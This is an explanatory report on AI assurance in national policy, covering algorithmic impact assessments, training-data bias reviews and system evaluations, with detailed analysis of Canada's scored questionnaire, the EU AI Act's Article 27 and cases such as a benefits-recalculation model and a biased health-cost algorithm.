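# AI assurance in national policy: impact assessments, system evaluations and training-data bias reviews

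## What is AI assurance, and what does each of its three main checks ask?

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust for a stated use, and communicating the findings to those who rely on it. The word comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books so that investors need not take the company's word. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for firms and regulators, describes measuring as gathering data on how a system functions, along with documents about its design. Evaluating means judging the system's risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a technical standard. Communicating can mean an internal report, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate. The department calls the goal "justified trust", meaning trust based on reliable evidence. People can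 trust a system that does not deserve it, but the department also counts it as a lost opportunity when they reject a trustworthy one.

*AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no standard process and no common terms. What one organisation calls a "risk assessment" partly overlaps with what another calls an "algorithm audit". Still, three checks appear repeatedly in law and policy: the impact assessment, the training-data bias review and the system evaluation.

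### One tool, three checks

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that ranks claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent, so its investigators can check the most suspicious ones first. A firm will train the model on the agency's records of past investigations. Governments have run real systems of this kind.

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what safeguards it needs. Assessors write it before the system is used and update it later, and they have to decide whether the agency should use the tool at all, and on what conditions. For a tool that ranks claims, they need to ask whether a high rank only opens a file or also stops the claimant's payments during the investigation, and how long that investigation takes. They also need to ask whether claimants can find out that a ranking played a part, whether they can appeal, and what happens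 to people whose irregular earnings make their claims look odd for innocent reasons. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, assessments typically involve identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating them. Ranking risks usually means weighing how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. The institute calls this step subjective because the order depends on whose risk the assessor has in mind. The plan should include the option of dropping the project if the risks are too great.

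A training-data bias review examines what the model will learn from its data. The agency's files reflect where its investigators looked, not necessarily where fraud occurred. If staff spent years checking single parents more often than other claimants, the files will contain more proven fraud by single parents and omit fraud that nobody looked for. A model trained on those files will learn the investigators' past suspicions along with whatever real pattern of fraud the files contain.

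Something similar happened in child welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) discusses a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would refer the child to the agency again, and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. The tool used both of these agency actions as substitutes for the abuse itself. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the system, objected that it used data from an unfair process to predict what the same process would do next.

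Reviewers also look for data that can stand in for protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. Discrimination law forbids unjustified unequal treatment based on these traits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives the example of a recruitment model that favoured candidates from a certain area. Home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so deleting the ethnicity column would not have solved the problem.

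A system evaluation is a test of what the tool does on chosen inputs, measured against stated criteria. Testers might feed it old claims whose outcomes the agency already knows, then count how many frauds reach the top of the list, how many honest claimants land there with them, and whether those figures differ between groups. A test of group differences, usually by an outsider, goes by the name of bias audit. (The department uses that term more broadly, for inspections of the input data as well.)

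### Why one answer does not give the others

A tool can pass its evaluation and still be the wrong thing to use. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment by a US research institute, calls this the "specification dilemma", meaning that a system can do as much harm by working exactly as specified as by failing to. In its example, an inaccurate facial recognition match can put an innocent person in a cell, while an accurate system can frighten people away from a demonstration. Even with very few ranking errors, the benefits tool would do serious harm if a high rank immediately stopped payments, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whether the agency has set it up that way.

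The reverse also happens. An agency could write a careful impact assessment that provides for human review and quick appeals, and then buy a tool that ranks claims no better than chance. The assessors would have relied on the accuracy the supplier promised.

The records also do not determine how the tool will behave. Skewed records are a good reason for suspicion, but the size of the error also depends on whether developers reweight records or drop variables, and on how far down the list the agency chooses to send its investigators. Even with representative records, a model can do worse on a group whose circumstances are more varied or harder to predict.

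A system evaluation can miss flaws in the training data. If testers score the tool against the same past investigations it learned from, a high score shows that the tool agrees with the past investigators, but not whether they were right. This is why the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tells organisations to combine several techniques, with a lighter set for low-risk uses and a heavier one where more is at stake.

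### From design to monitoring

The impact assessment should come first. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) recommends that public agencies do it before they sign a contract, while officials and the public can still object. The data review should take place after the developer has assembled the records and before it trains the model. An evaluation needs a working system, so it takes place between building and launch.

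All three checks are then repeated. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a system's behaviour can change with new inputs, and that new risks can emerge when it is used in a complicated place like a hospital or a school. It can be hard to tell when a change is big enough to justify a new check, so many methods also require checks at fixed intervals, such as once a year. The benefits tool needs repeat checks for another reason. After launch, the agency's new fraud records will come largely from claims the tool ranked highest, so anyone who retrains it on those records will be training it on the results of its own earlier choices. A review of the original data would not have covered this. Test results can also be a reason to revisit the impact assessment. If the tool turns out to be wrong three times as often for one group, the earlier judgement that it was acceptable rested on a false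 premise.

### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" for at least three different things, and many arguments about biased systems are really arguments between people using different ones.

One source of bias is unrepresentative data, where the records leave some groups out, count them too often or label them wrongly. Reviewers can find these faults without running the model.

Another is unequal error rates in the tool's results. Suppose testers run the tool on 1,000 honest claimants from each of two groups, and it places 50 people from one group and 150 from the other on the investigators' list. The false-alarm rates are 5% and 15%, and testers can measure this gap without knowing its cause. In a well-known real case, Gender Shades, a project led by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial facial recognition systems were least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women.

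Whether discrimination is unlawful is a legal question that depends on which trait is at issue, how the organisation treated people, and whether it had a justification that the law accepts, so statistics alone can't settle it. If the group with the 15% rate consists of disabled people, the agency has a case to answer. A gap affecting people who recently moved house may also be unfair, but moving house is not a protected characteristic. Discrimination can also occur when error rates are equal, for example if the tool treats everyone alike but caseworkers then pursue only the claimants with foreign names.

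EU law reflects the distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists prohibited discrimination as one possible result of bias, alongside damage to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also states that bias can come from the actions of the organisation using a high-risk system. Bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk, such as a risk-scoring tool for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from using public services.

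Metcalf and colleagues also warn that researchers' choices about what to measure can affect what assessors find. Much US work on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on groups protected by Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, so measures for those groups are well developed. Assessors who use the existing measures will tend to find the kinds of unfairness those measures are suited to detecting.

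### Who builds, who uses and who checks

Two main parties are responsible for all this, the provider and the deployer. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out how the AI Act defines them. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer. An agency that built the tool in-house and put it into service under its own name would be both.

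The roles can also shift. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that this may happen when a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the category subject to the Act's stricter duties.

The split matters because the firm knows how it built the model, while the agency knows what happens to a claimant after the ranking and, in this example, also owns the records.

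As to who does the checking, product testing has had a vocabulary for decades, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, gives the current version:

- First-party checking is done by whoever provides the thing under examination. An outside consultant whom the provider controls still counts as first-party.
- Second-party checking comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. The standard puts consumer groups here, and also regulators that protect consumers.
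- Third-party checking comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

The label depends on the checker's relationship to what is being checked, so one organisation can hold two labels at once. The benefits agency is a second party when it tests the firm's software and a first party when it assesses its own plan for using that software. The standard also distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, and an auditor can have one without the other. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts checks by developers, deployers and outside firms as assurance, but the government hopes that a growing market of outside firms will do more of it.

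### Where the checks came from

AI assurance took the idea of an outsider vouching for someone else's account from financial audit. It also borrowed from product testing, where requirements are written first and the product is then checked against them. The ISO/IEC vocabulary grew out of a short list of terms for certifying manufactured goods. Writing the requirements first works well for system evaluation but less well for impact assessment, where much of the work is deciding what the requirements should be.

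Impact assessment comes instead from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to publish a statement about it. Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a US research body, used this as their main model when they proposed algorithmic impact assessments in April 2018. They conceded that environmental statements had not ended environmental damage, but said the statements had made agencies more alert to it and had informed the public.

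Under their proposal, an agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", discloses each system it has or wants, assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and proposes a plan for giving outside researchers access. The public then comments. People who think the assessment is inadequate or the system's use is unfair can formally challenge it, and the agency repeats the process while the system is in use. The duty also covers systems an agency acquires without buying them. The data company Palantir, for example, had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

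The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, already required something similar. An organisation must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and consult the data protection authority if it finds that the risks are high. Reisman and colleagues thought this fell short of what public agencies owe people, because the organisation does not share the assessment with the public and no outside researcher reviews it.

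### Impacts and harms

Metcalf and colleagues question the word "impact". In their account, a harm is what happens to a person, whereas an impact is a measure that the designers of an assessment choose to represent it. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, but that estimate doesn't measure the illness of somebody who drinks the water. Data & Society give an example from hiring, where the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is losing the job unfairly. In the benefits example, two honest claimants count equally towards the 15% false-alarm rate, even if one lives on savings during the investigation and the other loses a home.

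Metcalf and colleagues' starkest case is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar, which Facebook commissioned from a consulting firm. The consultants worked through the internationally recognised rights and recorded impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, their report never mentioned the refugee crisis in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, though critics had accused Facebook of contributing to it.

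More careful assessors would not fully solve the problem, which is partly circular. An agency wants to know whether its list of harms is complete, but its tool for finding harms is the same assessment whose completeness is in doubt. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". Their solution requires technical experts, regulators and the people affected to agree on what is worth measuring, and a body with the power to order changes to receive the result. They expect an organisation that judges its own assessment to end up defining compliance for itself.

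The case studies are weaker than the argument. Neither Myanmar nor Allegheny County involved an algorithmic impact assessment, so they support the paper's claims only by analogy from older practices to one that had barely started. The argument holds without them, though, because any rate or score leaves out part of what people go through. The paper does not dismiss constructed measures as fictions. Some reflect the harm much more closely than others, and a benefits agency could find closer ones by asking people who have been through a fraud investigation how it affected them before deciding what to count.

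## How does an impact assessment work, and what does it establish?

Governments have designed impact assessments in two main ways. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire. The score places a system at one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must provide to the public. The European Union's AI Act requires a written account, without a score, of whom a system may harm and what its user will do about that harm. In both cases, the organisation that wants to use the system completes the assessment.

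### Canada's questionnaire

The Canadian rules come from the Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet that oversees how departments manage money, staff and technology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. A tool that ranks benefit claims for fraud investigators would need an assessment. The directive covers systems built on hand-written rules as well as machine learning, so even software too simple to be called AI can need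 one.

The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result shows which safeguards it will need to build, and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system it built. It publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

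The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department has taken to manage the risks. An earlier version had 51 and 34. Each scored answer is worth a fixed number of points. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, and in an example from the accompanying instructions, answering "yes" adds three points and "no" adds none. Many questions also have a text box for an explanation, but these explanations earn no points.

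The risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data are worth up to 55, with points added, for instance, for using personal information or drawing on several sources. Questions about impact are worth up to 52 and cover effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

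Under these weights, a department that chose the highest-scoring answer to every question about impact and the type of decision would collect 60 points, or 36% of the total, which is only Level II. The directive describes Level IV as covering decisions with very high impacts that are often irreversible, but a project needs about 128 points to reach that level and cannot earn them from impact alone. A high-stakes system would pick up points elsewhere, since it would almost certainly use personal data. Still, the score measures how complicated a project is and how much it relies on data about as much as it measures how the project could affect people.

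### From points to a level

A project's level depends on its score as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% and above.

A department takes 15% off its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing off if it earns less.

Suppose a project has a raw score of 90, which is 53% and therefore Level III. In the October 2025 version, the mitigation questions were worth up to 75 points, so a department needed 60 to reduce its score. With 60 points, the score falls by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. With 59 points, which can be a difference of a single "yes" answer, the score stays at 90 and the project remains at Level III, which has a different set of duties.

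The threshold also changes when the Secretariat edits the questions. By May 2026 the maximum mitigation score had risen to 77. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department now needs 62 points, and the same project with 60 or 61 would stay at Level III even though neither the system nor its safeguards had changed.

For many projects, the deduction does not change the level. It can move a project from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between about 86 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III only if it is between about 128 and 149. A project with a raw score of 110 would stay at Level III after the deduction, however good its safeguards were.

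The 80% rule also doesn't require a department to consult anyone. Consultation accounted for 10 of the 75 mitigation points in the October 2025 version, so a department that consulted nobody, inside or outside government, could still earn the other 65 and qualify. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to agree with affected people on what is worth measuring, but the Canadian score gives departments little incentive to seek that agreement.

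### What the level requires

The table combines the directive's 2023 text with the numbers of experts from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (January 2025).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two, with separate reports |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
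| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

At every level, the directive requires the department to publish the assessment, test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results, consult its lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. At Level I, the department must also publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common results. At higher levels, it must give the individual client an explanation when it refuses a benefit or service.

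The step from Level II to Level III matters most to the person affected by the decision, because a system can refuse someone without any official looking at the case at Level II but not at Level III. The project with the raw score of 90 drops from Level III to Level II when its department finds one more mitigation point.

Peer review is the main check on whether the department filled in the form honestly and competently. Under the guide, reviewers should first compare the answers with the documents and confirm the level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. Reviewers then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and how the model was developed, which usually takes one to three months. They need at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. Payment for the review is treated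 as a possible conflict.

Peer reviewers can report "major issues", which often call for substantial changes before launch, but the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme decides what to do about them. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. It must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, and is encouraged but not required to publish its own response. Under the guide, reviewers may also assess the documentation without reproducing the system's outputs, so a favourable peer review does not replace testing the system.

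The directive requires no peer review at Level I. This leaves a gap, because the first thing a reviewer checks is whether the level is right. An expert will go over the answers for a project wrongly scored at Level II, but nobody outside the department has to check one wrongly scored at Level I before the system goes live.

### When the department does not know

The Secretariat's instructions tell departments to answer every question, and to choose the lowest-scoring option where they do not know the answer.

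This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because the lowest score means the lowest risk. Suppose the department with the raw score of 90 had never looked into matters that account for six of those points. Its score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the project would be at Level II without any safeguards. Investigating a system thoroughly can therefore leave a team with heavier duties.

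The instruction is partly defensible, because at the design stage a team often can't know where its data will come from or how the model will work, and it has to complete the questionnaire again before launch. But the instruction also applies to that second round. Scoring unknown risks at the highest option would give departments a reason to investigate them, although it would also push many projects to Level III or IV just because they were at an early stage.

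A 2025 revision eased the problem for two important questions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments can now answer "unsure" when asked whether their training data represents the people they serve, and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. They then have to explain why they are unsure, which at least puts their uncertainty on the public record. But if "unsure" scores higher than the reassuring answer, a team that strictly follows the general instruction will still pick the reassuring answer.

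### One published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs the federal unemployment benefit, has published an assessment of a tool for sorting benefit claims. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a late employment record, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* puts the number of these recalculations at about 300,000 a year since 2013, with a surge to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

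To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers work on the others. Officials check a random sample of the closed cases by hand. If a client asks about a closed file, an officer carries out the recalculation.

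The project scored 30 risk points on an older version of the questionnaire. This put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review, public notice or special approval.

Most of the 30 points have little to do with claimants. Eighteen come from the questions about data, including four for using personal information, four for combining several sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. The department answered that the decision would have "little to no impact" on people's rights, their equality and dignity, their health and their economic interests, and each of those answers added one point.

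The department supports its answer about economic interests with a single figure, the model's 90% accuracy rate in identifying claims whose benefit would stay the same. It also names the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more.

The 90% could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case readers still wouldn't know how many underpaid people are among the files the department closes. It could also mean that 90% of the files the model marks "no change" really need none. In that case, if the department closed 100,000 files this way, 10,000 of them would have needed a different benefit rate, some higher and some lower. The assessment doesn't specify which reading is right or how large the underpayments might be, so readers can't tell whether "little to no impact" is true.

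One safeguard lets an underpaid claimant get the file reopened by asking about it, but people who don't know a recalculation was pending are unlikely to ask, and at Level I the department doesn't have to tell them that a model is sorting their files. The random checks don't depend on the claimant and could reveal how often the model makes this mistake, but the assessment doesn't give a sample size or an error rate at which the department would stop.

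Other answers look careless. The department pasted the same passage about reducing the backlog into six different boxes, including one meant to explain why the effect on people's rights is small and another meant to do the same for their equality, dignity and privacy. It wrote that the system would not harm the environment because officers would be able to focus on the files that matter to clients. It reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that it runs in a closed environment with no connections to any other system, which earned a mitigation point. It also reported that the model is not difficult to interpret, but that the system can't produce reasons for its recommendations.

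The department consulted its own lawyers, privacy office and policy staff, but nobody outside the federal government. It had not analysed the data using Gender-based Analysis Plus, a standard federal method for examining how a measure affects different groups. In the questionnaire, it reported no trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims. Yet the department clears its backlog faster by accepting that some underpaid people will go unnoticed, which is an obvious trade-off.

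The assessment establishes that the tool exists, what it is for and which safeguards the department says it has. It doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge whether the tool is a good idea, and the scoring didn't penalise the gaps. The tool may still help claimants who are owed money, who may well get it sooner if officers stop spending time on files that need no change. Anyone can now hold the department to its statements, and outsiders can spot the contradictions in them only because the department had to publish its answers.

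An assessment from Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), shows a limit to this openness. Its system for automating parts of a workflow scored 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, received no deduction and was rated Level II. The department wrote that it might not disclose the system's rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. This concern is reasonable because applicants could tailor their answers to known rules, but the rules of a rule-based system are what an outsider would most want to read. Here readers have to rely on the peer reviewer, who can get security clearance.

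### How Canada has revised the form

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge of the Canadian assessment regard it as a work in progress and have repeatedly changed its questions and scoring. The largest recent revision came in June 2025, after the fourth review of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the revision was meant to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring.

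Several of the new questions would have caught problems in the unemployment assessment. Departments now have to say how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, which the department had described as the worst case and then scored as minor. They also have to say whether some groups of clients would suffer the most significant negative effects. The department had answered no to the old question about "particularly vulnerable" clients, for a programme serving the unemployed. That question was changed to whether the programme serves "equity denied groups". Departments also have to explain how they arrived at their rating for rights and name the human rights frameworks they used.

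These questions make it harder to give an empty answer, but a department can still paste the same paragraph into every box. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, would have departments record client complaints, unexpected effects and each time an official overrode the system after launch, and use those records to correct problems. The records would document what happened to people, which a questionnaire completed before launch cannot do. The draft would also have a senior official approve a summary of how the system is fair and effective, and send it to the Secretariat before launch.

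### The EU's written assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights. These are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination, asylum and access to a court. The article doesn't use points or levels to rate a system. The Act's rules determine whether a system is high-risk before the assessment begins.

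Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires impact assessments from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services. It also covers any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, are exempt. An ordinary private employer that uses a high-risk recruitment tool therefore does not have to carry out this assessment, even though the tool may determine who gets a job.

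Before first using the system, the deployer has to set out:

1. the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
2. the period over which it will use the system, and how often;
3. the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms those people may suffer, taking into account the information from the provider;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
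6. what it will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The agency would have to explain under the first point whether a high rank from the fraud-ranking tool only opens a file or also stops payments. It might list single parents and people with irregular earnings under the third point, and it would describe under the fourth how a wrongful suspension of benefits would affect them. The fourth point also depends on the software firm's testing. If the firm never tested error rates for disabled claimants, the agency has little evidence unless it runs the tests itself.

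When the assessment is complete, the deployer notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and submits a filled-in template. The deployer does not have to wait for approval. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case or rely on one done by the provider, but it must update the information when something relevant changes. Public bodies also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The Act's preamble suggests consulting the people affected, but the article doesn't require it.

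The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to apply the Act, is responsible for the template. It was still drafting it in late 2025, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the EU on rights. Much depends on the template, because an assessor could fill in the six headings with a careful investigation or with six vague paragraphs.

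### Who gets to skip it

A deployer must complete the assessment only if its software counts as an AI system and as high-risk, and the agency has concerns about both conditions. Some of its interviewees thought the Act's definition of AI might exclude simpler methods such as logistic regression, a statistical technique for estimating probabilities. But simple models can also discriminate. Canada avoids this dispute because its directive covers any technology that assists a decision.

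The other way to avoid the high-risk duties is through a clause that the agency calls the "filter", which exempts a system in a high-risk area if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. The agency gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help officials determine the person's country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory, but if the analysis is wrong and the official doesn't correct it, the applicant could lose a valid claim. In some of the interviews, people discussing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

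A system that profiles individuals in one of the listed areas always counts as high-risk despite the filter, so a provider could not easily exempt a benefits fraud-ranking tool by calling it preparatory. Canada has a similar weakness, in that a department can reach Level I by describing its tool's effects as small, though it can't avoid the questionnaire by describing the tool as merely supportive.

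### Other written assessments

Four related instruments overlap with Article 27, and a public body in Europe could find itself using several of them on one project.

The data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation begins with personal data. An organisation describes how it will use the data, whether that use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, what risks the use creates for people and how the organisation will reduce them. Since the assessment is meant to cover people's rights and freedoms in general, a thorough one would already contain much of what Article 27 of the AI Act requires, and the Act lets the deployer build on it. In practice, an assessment that starts from data can easily be limited to security and storage periods. The Ontario Human Rights Commission recommends combining its own human rights assessment for AI with other assessments,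 because reducing bias in a system does not necessarily resolve problems with surveillance or privacy.

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch human rights assessment for the country's interior ministry in 2021. It guides a discussion among people from different professions. Participants first discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the model, and then how staff will use the output. In the last part, they ask which fundamental rights the algorithm would restrict, how seriously, and whether a less intrusive method could reach the same goal. European courts apply this test to restrictions on rights, but Article 27's six headings do not state it explicitly. A tool with modest risks and good safeguards can still fail the test if a less intrusive method, such as a letter reminding claimants to report their earnings, would have worked just as well.

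The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in 2024. Users first examine the context to decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. Involving affected people is a distinct part of the process. Users then rate possible harms by severity, number of people affected, reversibility and likelihood, and plan how to reduce them. HUDERIA gives more weight to affected people than Article 27 or the Canadian score, but it is voluntary guidance.

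ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, mainly gives companies advice on when to assess a system, who should take part and how to document and approve the result. It can help a firm make assessments routine, but it does not specify which effects on people are unacceptable.

### What organisations were doing before the duty applied

Between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI tools in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some had also checked for bias as a form of discrimination. Awareness of other rights was low, and many did not know how to assess them systematically.

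No one interviewed had a structured method, although public bodies in these fields have been subject to human rights law for decades. If the practice had grown naturally out of existing duties, the agency should have found at least a few examples. The findings do not show that anyone broke the law, because Article 27 did not yet apply at the time of the interviews, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. The organisations were also waiting for guidance. Interviews of this kind cannot show how common a practice is across Europe.

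Many interviewees were optimistic about the Act. Several, who had not yet had to do the work it requires, expected it to help providers build better systems and to create fair competition by holding everyone to the same rules.

### Do assessments change anything?

Critics often call impact assessments paperwork, and the unemployment assessment, with its pasted answers, supports this criticism. So does an older page for the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which gave the questionnaire's completion time as at least 35 minutes. That covers only entering the answers. A department that collects the evidence properly will spend far longer, but nothing in the scoring shows how long a department spent. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which helps people carry out these assessments, warns that they risk being superficial unless the assessors have real relationships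 with the communities a system affects.

The best evidence that impact assessments have an effect would be a list of projects that they stopped or changed. Canada's rules make such a list hard to compile. A department must publish its assessment before a system goes into service, so if officials drop a project because of the first questionnaire, they never have to publish anything. If they instead add a human decision-maker or remove a variable, the public sees only the second version of the assessment, which describes the improved system. The published assessments come almost entirely from projects that went ahead, and they would look much the same whether or not the process had improved those projects.

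So the lack of visible success stories is only weak evidence that the assessments fail, but it also means that supporters can't cite the published record as proof that the assessments work. Article 27 will have a similar problem, since it too applies only to organisations that go on to use the system.

Impact assessments can be useful even when they don't stop a project. In Canada, a Level III result means that a human must make the final decision and the department's top official must approve the system. Published assessments also help outsiders find out which systems the government is running. Canada used them as one source for the first version of its public AI register in 2025. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* contains an assessment of a model that helps process applications to extend study permits. A student whose application is delayed can learn from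 it that a model may have been involved.

These benefits come from disclosure and fixed rules, and they would exist even if filling in the form improved nobody's judgement. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare what a department planned before the assessment with what it built afterwards. Canadian departments already document both. If the Secretariat required them to publish the design-stage version alongside the final one, including for abandoned projects, outsiders could count the changes.

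## What can a review of training data find, and what does it miss?

Canadian departments can now answer "unsure" when the federal questionnaire asks whether their training data represents the people they serve. To give a firmer answer, someone has to review the records. For the benefits agency that wants to rank claims by fraud risk, that means reviewing its files on past investigations. Reviewers can find problems such as groups with too few records or columns that reveal a claimant's ethnicity. They have much more trouble telling whether a pattern comes from how claimants behaved or from how the agency kept its records.

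### Where the records came from

The review starts with who collected the data, when, and for what purpose. The agency's investigators opened these files to recover money, not to measure how common fraud is, so they wrote down what they needed to recover it. If the agency relaxed its rules on part-time earnings three years ago, an older file may record as fraud something that claimants can now do legally.

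Reviewers then compare the records with the people whose claims the tool will rank. If disabled people make up 20% of claimants but only 6% of the records, the model has little data about them to learn from, and a warning sign that is reliable for other claimants may mean something different for them.

The number of records per group falls quickly when reviewers combine traits. In a file of 10,000 claims, a group that makes up 5% of claimants has 500 records. If 4% of those people also belong to a second small group, 20 records remain, and at a fraud rate of 5% only one would be fraudulent. Reviewers can't judge the quality of that group's records from one fraud case.

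### What the label measures

A label is the answer the model learns to predict, in this case "fraud" or "no fraud". Reviewers need to know whether the label is equally reliable for every group.

Suppose the agency's file covers two groups of 5,000 claimants, and 5% of each group commits fraud. Investigators randomly check 40% of group A but only 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
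| Claimants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Actual frauds | 250 | 250 |
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds recorded | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Frauds missed | 150 | 225 |

In this file, group A appears to commit four times as much fraud as the other group because the label covers 40% of the real cases in group A and only 10% in the other. A reviewer who checked only group sizes would miss this, since each group makes up exactly half of the file.

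A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, and its users treated high costs as a sign of high need. It did not use race, but among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. In a simulation that changed which patients were selected to close the gap in illness, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

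Checking the cost records for errors would not have revealed this, because the records were correct. The software also predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. A reviewer of the benefits files would similarly need evidence from outside the files, such as a fresh check of randomly chosen claims.

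### Stand-ins for protected characteristics

Data other than home addresses can also stand in for ethnicity. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, a working paper by the Dutch legal researcher van Bekkum (2024), shows how to look for such proxies. In its example, a government body wants to find students who falsely claim to live away from home, which gets them a larger grant. Its software uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' house, but not their ethnicity. To find out whether any of these factors stands in for ethnicity, the body has to know the students' ethnicities and calculate how strongly each factor correlates with them.

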